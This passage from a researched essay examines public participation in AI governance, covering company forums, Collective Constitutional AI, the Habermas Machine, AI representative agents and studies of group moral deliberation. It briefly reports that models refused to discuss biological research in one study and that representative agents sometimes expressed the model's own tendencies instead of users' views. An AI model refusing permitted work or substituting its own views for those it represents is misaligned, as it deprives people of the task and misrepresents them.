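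Aytac's *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* goes further, proposing that boards of randomly selected citizens have authority over the algorithms of large online platforms. That would give the public real power, but a lottery would still select few of the people most affected by any particular algorithm. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay in Noema, instead proposes a global consultation through the AI companies' own products, because no government or broadcaster can reach as many people so quickly. The companies would then control the channel through which the public judged them, so someone else would need to write the questions and hold the data.

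### What the companies have changed

Meta says that its forums inform its products and policies, and promises regular updates on their impact. Its overview page, updated in June 2026, lists six forums since 2022 but only one specific change, which Meta had also cited in March. After a forum on bullying in the metaverse, Meta added "mute assist", which detects speech automatically in public virtual worlds, to its tools for creators. Meta gives this only as an example, so there may be others, and it says that long-term questions can take time to affect decisions. Still, the page lists no change from the four later forums, which dealt with generative AI, AI agents and wearables.

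Other companies have been more specific, connecting public input to particular wording. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights, which came from its public-input project, Collective Constitutional AI. In 2025, OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and reported which disagreements had led it to change the text. In both cases, the company decided which input to accept.

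The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began publishing proposals in 2026, is trying to secure a place for the public in international decisions. It wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to AI governance, and it wants community decisions about AI to take account of everyone they affect. About 30 organisations support the campaign, including the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute and Connected by Data, its interim secretariat. The campaign launched a white paper in July, then published recommendations for the next United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies.

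The toolkit could let communities choose their own questions, which the company forums do not allow. But even a community that reaches a clear conclusion will need a government or company to act on it. The recommendations to the United Nations are requests, so their effect depends on what the organisers of the next dialogue do with them.

### The case for advice without power

Defenders of advisory forums can reply that information is valuable even if nobody gives up authority. Without WeBuildAI, the charity's staff would have gone on assuming that volunteers wanted short journeys. STELA's researchers would have known anyway that bad advice is harmful, but the discussions taught them more about how it can put someone off applying for a scholarship. Companies otherwise learn about users mainly from complaints and usage data, which reveal little about people who gave up on a product or never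 used it. A company that wants to avoid harm can act on what it learns from a forum, but it might consult nobody if it had to grant participants a veto.

This is a good argument for holding the forums, but it does not support the claim that the public has authorised what a company then does. *The Right to AI* (2025) also warns that repeated consultation without visible results may lead to participation fatigue. A company that runs an advisory forum should at least tell participants beforehand that their role is advisory, and afterwards what it did with their advice.

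### What evidence of influence would look like

A company can say that a forum "informed" its decisions even if the forum changed nothing. Better evidence would begin with a record of what the organisation intended to do before it heard from anyone. Suppose the benefit agency plans in March to stop payments as soon as the detector flags a claim. In April, a panel of claimants recommends that payments continue until an investigator has reviewed the flag. In June, the agency publishes a reply to each recommendation, with reasons for those it rejects, and instructs staff to follow this one. A year later, an outside auditor checks a sample of cases and finds that payments did continue.

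Those documents would show that the plan changed after the panel met and that the change reached claimants. They would not prove that the panel caused the change, since a court case or a newspaper investigation in May might have caused it instead. Minutes of the meeting where officials discussed the recommendation would help settle whether the panel was the cause.

The full list of recommendations matters as much as any single success, because an organisation that receives 20 and adopts only the five cheapest can truthfully report five changes without mentioning the other 15. The most convincing evidence of influence would be an organisation giving up something it wanted, such as a profitable feature or a launch date, because the people affected had refused it.

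## The case for deliberation assisted by AI

The benefit agency could invite a panel of claimants to a meeting, but a panel of 20 would leave out nearly everyone affected by a chatbot with users in almost every country. Supporters of deliberation assisted by AI want to consult very large numbers of people and use AI to find what they can agree on. They consider a judgement robust if people who usually disagree with each other would still endorse it.

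### The argument from scale

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) begins with the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, these rules drew complaints of unfairness, and a long series of public consultations followed. The consultations produced an algorithm that weighs ten variables and that doctors and patient groups widely praised, but the process took 20 years. AI systems reach billions of people and their developers change them monthly, so by the time such a slow consultation ended, the system it assessed would no longer exist.

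Gathering even a small group is expensive. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) lists travel, venues and facilitator training among the costs. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) notes that in-person assemblies often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Fishkin describes the underlying problem as a trilemma between equality, mass participation and deliberation. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote without requiring discussion, while a deliberative poll provides equality and discussion for a few hundred people.

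The most modest use of AI is to automate the moderator. Stanford's online platform does this for video discussions, ideally of 8 to 15 people, and more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Automated moderation makes deliberation cheaper to organise, but participants still spend hours talking to each other. More ambitious methods also save participants' time, mostly by removing the conversation.

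### Mapping agreement

One way to find agreement in a large population is to have people vote on one another's statements. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a list of principles it calls a constitution. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, it tested whether the public could write one. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants marked statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, leaving 275 statements.

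Software grouped participants who had voted alike and found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that agreed, and a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. If one group is exactly twice the size of the other, a statement with 87% support in both groups scores 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76 and gets in. A statement with 98% support in the larger group and 65% in the smaller scores 0.98 × 0.65 = 0.64 and fails, although 87% of all participants still agree with it. The formula therefore protects the smaller group from being outvoted by the larger one.

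The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. Support of 90% in each of two groups gives 0.81, but the same support in each of four gives 0.66, which would fall below the cut-off. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off to keep the 95 highest-scoring ideas because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 and they wanted to compare the two. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, wrote 21 sample statements to start the voting, and rejected proposals that this kind of training could not implement, such as having the AI report illegal activity. They explain these decisions and published the data, so others can check how much the decisions mattered.

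About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more weight on accessibility for disabled people and on impartiality, which the marginalised communities in STELA had also emphasised more than developers did. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories. But its answers to political survey questions resembled Americans' opinions slightly less, across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to answer more often. They had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

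Huang and colleagues also did not ask participants which principle should prevail when two conflict. They left this, the hardest part of interpretation, to the model. The bank that wanted to use images of customers' faces had the same difficulty with its list of principles. Participants also could not question the author of a statement or answer an objection, so the exercise was closer to a survey that respondents help to write than to deliberation. Public bodies are also interested in such exercises. The *Summary* from Sitra, Finland's innovation fund, describes a national online discussion intended to produce a rulebook for AI in public services from citizens' opinions.

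### Mediation

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It gives groups of up to five people a text to respond to, and they spend about 15 minutes on each question.

1. Each person writes a short opinion, with reasons, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32.
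3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on the opinion that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The group sees the leading drafts and ranks them itself.
5. Each person criticises the winning statement. The system drafts revisions and selects among them in the same way, and the group votes again.

The voting rule, known as the Schulze method, compares the drafts two at a time. Suppose five people discuss the fraud detector. Two want the agency to scrap it, two want the agency to use it as planned, and one wants payments to continue until an investigator has reviewed each flag. If the first four all prefer this compromise to the opposing side's position, it beats scrapping the detector by three votes to two, and beats the original plan by the same margin. It wins although only one person ranked it first. (The method has a further procedure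 for cases where the drafts beat each other in a circle.)

According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. This preference is modest, but the machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Tessler and colleagues add that groups were less divided afterwards, and that a demographically representative sample produced similar results. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. After the round of criticism, the revised statements gave minorities more than proportional weight, which some people will consider a strength and others a bias.

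Participants never talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues think people may be more candid when nobody is there to disapprove, but accept that this gives them less opportunity to build trust and empathy. The machine's users can also only criticise a text that combines everyone's views, which is far from the open questioning that Habermas had in mind. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that searches for the statement that people most agree with may be designed for the wrong goal.

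The argument from scale requires much larger groups than five. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables' statements ten at a time until one remains. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But the researchers warn that seeking a statement that very many people will endorse might produce something short and bland. The predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and some participants might misstate their opinions to influence the result in their favor.

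### AI representatives

With a mediator, people still have to read, write and vote. An AI representative interviews someone once and then takes part in discussions on their behalf. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website of this kind in *Habermolt*. Each user's agent keeps written notes from its interviews, and it joins a discussion and submits an opinion if it judges the notes sufficient. It also ranks the available group statements and can propose new ones. The Schulze method selects the winning statement, and users can later correct anything the agent did.

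Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The opinions were more alike when agents worked from their notes than when they had just interviewed the user on the topic, though only 33 opinions followed such an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were partly expressing the language model's own tendencies instead of their users' views. If so, a large number of agents might give a misleading impression of broad agreement.

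### Which instructions gain influence

In November, researchers mostly at Google DeepMind published a much larger test of representation, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). They first had agents write rules for large groups of AI agents that work together, but the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity in all 1,000 discussions. The researchers therefore had agents representing five simulated people split a limited budget between four priorities on a topic such as privacy or deepfakes, while a separate AI wrote and revised the group's decision.

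Anthis and colleagues measured influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one the represented person wanted. The measure is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets, in percentage points. Here is an invented example on privacy:

| Priority | Person's budget | Group's budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require consent to use personal data | 40% | 25% | 15 |
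| Limit government surveillance | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| Collect less data | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| Let people own their data and be paid for it | 10% | 20% | 10 |

The differences add up to 40, and half of that is 20, so the score is 100 − 20 = 80. Halving the sum avoids counting the same money twice, once as a shortfall in one place and once as an excess in another. A score of 100 means the budgets are identical, and 0 means they have no spending in common.

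Someone with typical preferences would score well even if their agent did nothing, so a single score is weak evidence of the agent's influence. To measure that influence, the researchers assigned the agents' instructions at random and compared average scores. They started 6,000 discussions and lost 53 because models refused to discuss biological research, which left 5,947. They then ran another 6,000 using only Google's Gemini models. The table gives effect sizes from this second set.

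| What the researchers varied | Effect in the main experiment | Size of effect with Gemini models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of messages (5 to 100 words) | Longer messages gained influence | 0.36 points per 10 words |
| Cooperativeness (1 to 10) | Less cooperative agents gained influence | 0.34 points per step |
| Stating preferences in numbers | Gained influence | 2.45 points |
| Exaggerating those numbers | Gained less than accurate numbers did | 2.12 points, not significantly different from accurate numbers |
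| Speaking order | Later speakers gained influence | 0.44 points per position |
| Style, from personal stories to structured logic | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Underlying model | Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least | 1.28 points between the most and least influential |

These effects are large relative to the benefit of having a representative at all. In the Gemini experiment, a group's budget scored 75.0 on average for the people represented in it and 68.8 for people who were not, a difference of about 6 points. Writing 100 words instead of 5 adds about 3.4 points, being as uncooperative as possible rather than as cooperative as possible adds about 3.1, and stating numbers adds about 2.5. If these effects are additive, the best instructions beat the worst by 9 points, so how someone briefs an agent could matter more than whether they have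 one.

Anthis and colleagues tried to prevent unequal influence by giving agents aliases, which hid the status of the people they represented, and limiting each agent to one message per round. These measures address part of what Sanders and Young disliked about human discussion, but people who know how to instruct an agent still have an advantage. If everyone learned to demand long, stubborn messages, that advantage would presumably disappear, but so would much of the willingness to compromise. However, language models simulated the people in these experiments, so the results do not show what instructions real people would give.

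### Speaking for oneself or through an agent

The same study included a preregistered experiment, meaning the researchers had recorded their hypotheses in advance. The 746 participants were Americans from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each went through three processes in random order and rated them.

| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction (1 to 10) |
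|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Representation | Gave an interview to an agent, which then spoke for them in a discussion between agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which wrote the budget without a discussion | 6.1 |

Participants considered direct discussion and representation fairer than the single AI, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues emphasise that representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, a figure that matches the questionnaire participants completed after each process. The reported effect sizes imply that representation closed about 58% of the gap on the final side-by-side rating and only about 40% on ratings given during the processes.

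People also changed their own views more when they took part directly. Their preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent represented them. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it fits the idea that answering objections oneself has more effect than leaving them to an agent. Some of the movement in both cases may be ordinary inconsistency, because no comparison group filled in the budget twice with nothing in between.

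Even in the direct discussions, the other deliberators were AI agents, so no participant heard another person's reasons or could try to persuade one. When asked to compare representation with a discussion among humans, which the study did not offer, people were evenly split. Some participants found it hard to keep up with the AI agents, so a human group might have made direct discussion more attractive.

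Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". Participants whose agents were less cooperative liked being represented by an agent more, relative to direct discussion. A company selling such agents would have a reason to make them stubborn, since its customers would be happier and would get more of what they wanted from the group. Four-fifths of participants were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate the system.

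Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation rather than replace it. They consider agents especially promising for technical questions and for decisions that depend on confidential company or government information. The experiment covered neither. Confidentiality would also make an agent harder to correct, because the person it represented could not see everything it was responding to.

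### Who would take part

These studies recruited people who were willing to use the system. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, asked whether people would join in the first place. They showed 1,850 German adults short descriptions of tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, and randomly attributed each task to AI or to humans. The share willing to take part was 47.4% when humans did the task and 40.0% when AI did. The share expecting a good-quality deliberation was 56.9% with humans and 47.5% with AI. Among people who had firmly rejected at least one AI-run format, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

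The respondents only read descriptions, and some might have changed their minds after trying a system that worked well, but people who stay away never try one. The reluctance was strongest among those who saw AI as risky, and weaker among those who saw benefits in it or thought it could have human qualities. This is a particular problem when the subject is AI. A forum on whether the benefit agency should use a fraud detector would lose many of the people most likely to object before it began, while a forum on hospital parking might still work without people who distrust AI. Organisers could recruit by attitude to AI as well as by age and education, or offer a version run by humans.

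A randomised experiment in Finland should help to separate the benefits of using AI in deliberation from the drawbacks. In April 2026, 470 students at the University of Turku met online in 86 small groups to discuss how students should use AI in their studies. As Jäske, Kulha and colleagues explain in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, the experiment independently varies whether groups use AI to learn about the topic and whether they use it to bring different viewpoints together. The researchers surveyed students before and after the discussions to compare the effects on knowledge, attitudes and trust. Unlike the participants in the DeepMind experiment, the students deliberated with other people.

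The researchers have yet to publish the comparison, but *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026) reports the recommendations and overall satisfaction. Each group spent about two hours with a trained facilitator and wrote three recommendations, 258 in all. Many asked for clear rules in every course, and the organisers' summary includes a warning that AI should not replace students' own thinking. On a scale from 0 to 10, students rated the fairness of the drafting process 8.4 on average and their opportunities to speak 9.0. These averages combine groups that used AI in different ways, so they cannot show whether AI helped. The students had also volunteered, and 89% of those surveyed mentioned the €80 payment as a reason.

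### Whether losers accept the outcome

Even a group that finds common ground will often have to make a decision that some members oppose. Political scientists call those members' willingness to accept the decision as legitimate "losers' consent". Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI could increase it without seeking consensus. Their system held 45-minute spoken interviews about work and personal experience, and used them to predict each person's support for policies such as a higher minimum wage. It then displayed the interviewees on a chart. Users had to open the profiles of three people with contrasting views, where they could read about each person's life and hear recordings of them describing it.

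In a randomised experiment with 181 people, every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and saw people on the other side as more rational. The display did not consistently make them more willing to engage with those people. The benefit came from encountering others' experiences, which people don't have to do when an AI represents them.

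These decisions did not affect the participants' own lives, and a family that has just lost its payments may be harder to reconcile to the outcome. Whether a decision deserves acceptance also matters. The benefit agency could use moving recordings of taxpayers and investigators to persuade claimants to accept a detector that still treats them unfairly, and higher legitimacy scores would then be a reason for concern.

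### Whether anyone has reached the agreed judgement

In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines someone who spends an hour writing about their city's budget and then reads an AI summary that reports a consensus they never accepted. Language models tend to understate disagreement when they summarise, so the summary may describe a judgement that nobody holds, and with 15,000 responses neither the participants nor the organisers can easily check it.

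Participants in the public constitution project voted on separate statements, typically a few dozen of the 275, and never on the finished document. Even if each statement is popular, few people may accept the whole list. If each of 95 ideas had 95% support and people's disagreements were independent, fewer than one person in 100 would accept them all (0.95⁹⁵ is about 0.008). Real disagreements overlap, so the share would probably be higher, but the votes do not show that anyone endorsed the whole constitution.

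The Habermas Machine has a better claim, because participants read the text, criticised it and chose it over alternatives. But they may have chosen it as the least bad option, like the four people who accepted a compromise about the fraud detector even though none of them ranked it first. Tessler and colleagues say that common ground consists of propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them. That is a sensible aim for a mediator, but it fits awkwardly with statements of shared values that begin "We believe".

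One defence is that laws and treaties work in the same way. A legislator may vote for a bill containing clauses she dislikes, and the law is still legitimate because people with the authority to reject it accepted it. The benefit agency could treat a mediated text as a settlement of this kind if claimants had similar authority. To cite the text as evidence that the detector is fair, the agency would also need someone who holds that judgement and can give reasons for it.

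A simple test of whether the participants had reached a shared judgement would be to return to them a week later with a case they had not discussed, such as the detector's treatment of seasonal workers. Each person would say, without the mediator's help, what the agreed text requires in that case and why. If their answers broadly matched, they would have reached at least part of one. If the answers conflicted, the text would be as vague as the published AI principles that Mittelstadt criticised.

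## Does discussion improve ethical judgement or only change it?

A group can agree on what a principle requires and still be wrong. Supporters of the methods described so far often hope that discussion makes this less likely, but they tend to treat three separate claims as one: that discussion changes people's views, that it leaves them better informed, and that it improves their judgements.

Suppose the benefit agency gathers 20 people to discuss its fraud detector. Beforehand, 8 want the agency to use it, and afterwards 14 do. A comparison with similar people who didn't take part would show whether the event caused the change. A quiz on how many of the detector's flags are wrong would show whether participants had learned anything. Neither would show whether the 14 are right, because they may have given in to a confident speaker, and someone who knows the error rates exactly can still weigh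 them badly.

Factual questions are easier to study because researchers can compare a group's answer with the truth. A 2018 experiment listed in Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* found that combining answers from a few small debates was more accurate than combining the individual answers of a large crowd. Researchers cannot look up whether it is ethically acceptable for an agency to stop a family's payments because of a flag that has a 47% chance of being correct. To say that discussion improved a judgement like this, they first need a standard of good judgement, and people who disagree about the case may also disagree about the standard.

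### Substitutes for a correct answer

Researchers therefore measure things they expect to accompany good judgement. Each is informative, but a bad judgement could score well on any of them.

| What researchers measure | Why it might indicate better judgement | How a bad judgement could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the relevant facts | People who misunderstand a system may support uses they would otherwise reject | Someone knows the error rates but does not care who suffers from them |
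| Quality of the talk | People who give reasons and answer objections are more likely to notice mistakes | Someone argues politely and at length for an unfair rule |
| Fit between reasons and preferences | A person whose preferences ignore their own reasons has probably missed something | A prejudice can be perfectly coherent |
| Agreement with experts | Experts have spent longer on the problem | Experts may share a blind spot or an interest |
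| Persistence in private | It suggests that people did more than defer to the group | People can hold on to a mistake for years |

Resistance to irrelevant influences may be a better standard than any of these. Philosophers' verdicts on moral dilemmas shifted with the order of the cases, even when they had been told to reflect, and almost everyone accepts that the order of two familiar cases should make little difference. If people who discussed the cases in groups shifted less than people who thought alone, discussion would have improved their judgement, whichever moral theory is correct. The improvement would be modest, because people can give the same wrong answer in either order.

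### Groups judging moral dilemmas

In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) asked people to rate how acceptable it was to break a moral norm to benefit a larger number of people. In one case, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, but ignores it because the story would wreck a trade deal that would create 10,000 jobs. People rated the cases alone, then in groups, then alone again. A higher acceptability rating counted as a more utilitarian judgement.

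Keshmirian gives the details in a thesis that includes the study. In the first experiment, 73 people in 16 groups privately rated 16 cases on a scale from 1 to 7. Each group then discussed eight of the cases, with three minutes to agree on a rating for each. Afterwards, everyone privately rated all 16 again. The eight undiscussed cases show how much ratings change when people rate a case twice without discussing it.

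The groups' ratings were more utilitarian than the private ratings their members gave before or afterwards. In the statistical model, the odds of a higher rating were about 45% greater in the group stage. Private ratings did not detectably change, whether or not the group had discussed the case. Participants had apparently agreed to joint judgements that they did not hold once they were alone. If an improvement must persist in private, these discussions changed the groups' ratings but did not improve their members' judgement.

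The second experiment involved 70 people in 15 groups, who discussed eight of the cases by video call. The average rating was 3.87 in the first private stage, 4.11 in groups and 4.01 in the second private stage. The rise from the first private stage to the group stage was statistically significant, but the final average did not differ significantly from either of the earlier ones. Part of the shift may therefore have lasted, although Keshmirian describes it as short-lived here too.

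Keshmirian favours the explanation that breaking a norm is stressful and that being with other people reduces the stress. Participants in the second experiment did report less anxiety after the group stage than after first judging alone. However, their anxiety fell further in the last private stage. If stress were the main cause, their ratings should have been most utilitarian in that stage, but they were not. Keshmirian suggests that the group's calming effect carried over, which explains the lower anxiety but not the ratings.

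Researchers disagree about whether groups make more utilitarian judgements than individuals. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* used a computational model to separate three possible causes of such a shift, and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals but no less concerned about norms and no less reluctant to act. In *Compromising on Moral Issues*, Germar reports two preregistered studies with evidence against a utilitarian shift. Participants rated how acceptable and how morally required both options were in each of ten dilemmas. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required than individuals had.

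If one person thinks the agency must use the detector and another thinks it must not, they may still be able to agree that either course is permissible. Germar calls this the least common denominator. An ethics workshop could easily do the same, concluding that a system is "acceptable with safeguards" because participants found it hard to agree on anything stronger. Germar also found that groups moved towards the opinion most members already held. Members' later private judgements changed too, unlike in Keshmirian's first experiment.

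The direction of the shift also depends on the problem. Keshmirian cites an experiment by Ueshima and colleagues in which pairs or groups who briefly discussed how to divide limited resources became less utilitarian, favouring the worst off. Even a reliable shift would not settle whether discussion improves judgement, because a utilitarian would welcome greater attention to consequences, while a Kantian might think the group had persuaded itself to excuse a wrong.

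Some psychologists tried to avoid this problem by scoring people's reasoning instead of their verdicts. They used Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which place reasoning from general principles above reasoning from rules or rewards. Keshmirian cites several of these studies, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, in which groups of students reasoned at a higher stage than individuals. These results are encouraging for anyone who accepts Kohlberg's ranking, but it is itself a contested view about which moral reasons are best.

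These findings also bear on proposals to let AI agents deliberate for people. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift in groups of language models, though the mechanism differed. When agents discuss a dilemma, their joint answer may therefore not be a neutral average of the views they started with.

### Two minutes on a contested case

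In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) presented four moral cases to the audience of a public event in Buenos Aires. In one, a laboratory deletes an AI program every night and restarts it in a different version. The program can hold a conversation and appears to be self-aware. One day it says it is afraid and asks the researchers not to delete it, but they follow the protocol and delete it. The other cases concerned an abortion at 20 weeks, parents who smother a crying baby to save the rest of the family from soldiers, and two siblings who have consensual sex.

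The 3,288 participants rated how acceptable each action was from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt. They then formed groups of three and had up to two minutes per case to agree on a rating, or to record that they could not. Finally, they gave private ratings again. A second study of 582 people in Vancouver used two cases, including the AI one, but there was no time for the final ratings.

The reported sample sizes imply that the Buenos Aires groups agreed in about 73% of their discussions. They agreed more often when the members with extreme ratings were unsure and the member in the middle was confident. The middle member's rating also had the most influence on the group's rating.

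This influence helps explain why some groups became more extreme and others more moderate. If three people rate an action 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3. If they all then adopt the middle rating, 9, their average moves away from the scale's midpoint of 5. If they had started at 4, 5 and 9, an average of 6, adopting the middle rating would have moved them to the midpoint. In the experiment, average private ratings became more extreme in 41.1% of discussions and less extreme in 42.5%. The moves towards the midpoint were larger, averaging 1.49 points compared with 1.11 for the moves away from it.

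To measure how much people change their answers without discussion, Navajas and colleagues had 98 students rate the same cases twice, with a quiz about city populations in between. In this control group, 12.8% of those with extreme ratings changed them, compared with 45.5% after discussion. The students were younger than most of the audience, but age is unlikely to account for such a large gap, so discussion did change minds.

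Discussion also made people more certain. Average confidence rose by 0.52 points on the 10-point scale among people whose group had agreed, and by 0.21 among people whose group had not. People can't learn much about abortion in two minutes, so some of this added confidence probably came from finding that others would agree to the same number. This is awkward for anyone who follows Rawls in treating certainty as one mark of a considered judgement, because a brief conversation can apparently make people more certain without giving them much new reason to be.

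In the AI case, the average private rating for deleting the program changed very little, from 6.6 before discussion to 6.8 afterwards. Groups that agreed gave it an average of 7.2, but this figure leaves out the groups that could not agree.

### Groups that became more extreme

The best-known evidence against group discussion comes from a 2005 study by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie. They brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. People from each city met in small groups, usually of six, to discuss civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and global warming.

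Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie report in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) that the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative on all three issues. Opinions within each group became more alike, while the two cities moved further apart. Deference to others in the room cannot fully explain this, because the same researchers found in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010) that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more uniform.

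*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) predicted this pattern. It defines group polarisation as the tendency of deliberating groups to move towards a more extreme point in the direction their members already favoured. One cause is that people who want the group's approval adjust their position to match or slightly exceed the prevailing view. Another is that members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Six opponents of the fraud detector may each arrive with a different objection and leave with all six, having heard almost nothing in its favour.

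Polarisation is hard to assess because people in a discussion hear only the arguments that group members raise. If six people each raise a different objection to the detector, each learns five from the others. All six objections might be true, and the group's new position could be correct, since the right answer need not lie in the middle. But the group would have become more certain in the same way if the detector had been excellent, because who was in the group determined which arguments came up.

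Defenders of mini-publics reply that the Colorado groups were like-minded by design and lacked the balanced briefing and trained moderators of a deliberative poll. Good evidence supports part of this reply. An experiment in Tanzania, described below, randomly assigned people to discussion groups of about 15, and a group's initial majority view did not affect how its members' opinions changed. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) measured changes of opinion in a large randomised experiment on American fiscal policy and found patterns inconsistent with Sunstein's law. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) studied a national event with more than 500 American voters, in which supporters of the two main parties moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them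 most.

The mix of views in a group probably matters more than the moderator. The Buenos Aires groups had no briefing or moderator, yet they moved towards the extremes no more often than away from them. But like-minded groups do not always polarise. *Deliberation in group decisions* reports an experiment in which discussion made even groups of selfish participants less extreme, though the effect disappeared when participants went back to deciding alone.

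The defenders' reply can also become circular. *Deliberative Distortions?* treats deliberation as a matter of degree, from an ideal exchange in which people weigh every argument without coercion down to talk with no substance. This is sensible, but it lets defenders claim that any group that went wrong was not deliberating enough. To avoid this, organisers should state in advance which conditions they think are necessary, then report what happened whenever those conditions held.

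The reply offers little support for having engineering teams interpret AI principles. A team's members work for the same company, share a professional background and want their product to succeed, so they resemble a Boulder group more than a national sample. Google's facilitators recommend using a devil's advocate to prevent premature consensus, but even that person may not know the best opposing arguments.

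### Separating information from discussion

A deliberative poll gives people briefing papers, expert panels and conversations with strangers, and any of these could change their opinions. Knowing which of them did matters for cost as well as theory, because if reading alone causes the change, an organiser could send everyone the briefing without paying for a meeting.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, tested the effects of discussion during a weekend poll near New Haven, Connecticut. The 133 participants considered whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new commercial developments. Everyone received briefing materials on both issues beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned groups to discuss either the airport or revenue sharing first, and surveyed everyone after the first session.

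At that point, half the participants had discussed revenue sharing, and the rest had only had the chance to read about it and chat informally. *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by the randomised-trial research network J-PAL, reports that opinions shifted dramatically among those who had discussed it and not at all among the rest. Discussion had a smaller effect on opinions about the airport. The region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year but mentioned revenue sharing only seven times, so participants had probably already heard most of the arguments about the airport.

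The sessions also made people's preferences on the less familiar issue more orderly. The agency's options can be placed on a line, from scrapping the detector, to using it only after a human review, to using it as planned. Someone who most wants to scrap it would normally prefer the review to the original plan, because the review is closer on that line. Such preferences, which political scientists call single-peaked, make it less likely that majority votes will form a cycle in which each option loses to another. This helps a body that has to decide, but a group with orderly preferences could still choose a bad option.

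The New Haven design separates the effects of the formal sessions from those of everything that came before them. Each session included both small-group discussions and expert panels, so the design does not distinguish their effects. Participants may have learned more from the experts than from each other.

Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, ran a much larger experiment in Tanzania, which had recently discovered natural gas. They interviewed 2,001 adults across the country about how the government should manage the gas and its revenue. A randomly chosen group watched a video of about 30 minutes on the arguments for and against each policy. The researchers invited 401 people from this group to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam with small-group discussions and expert panels, and 370 attended. Interviewers phoned participants some weeks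 later.

The table shows the effect of each treatment relative to areas where nobody saw the video. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions varied at the start.

| Outcome | Video only | Video and two-day event |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for paying the revenue to citizens in cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
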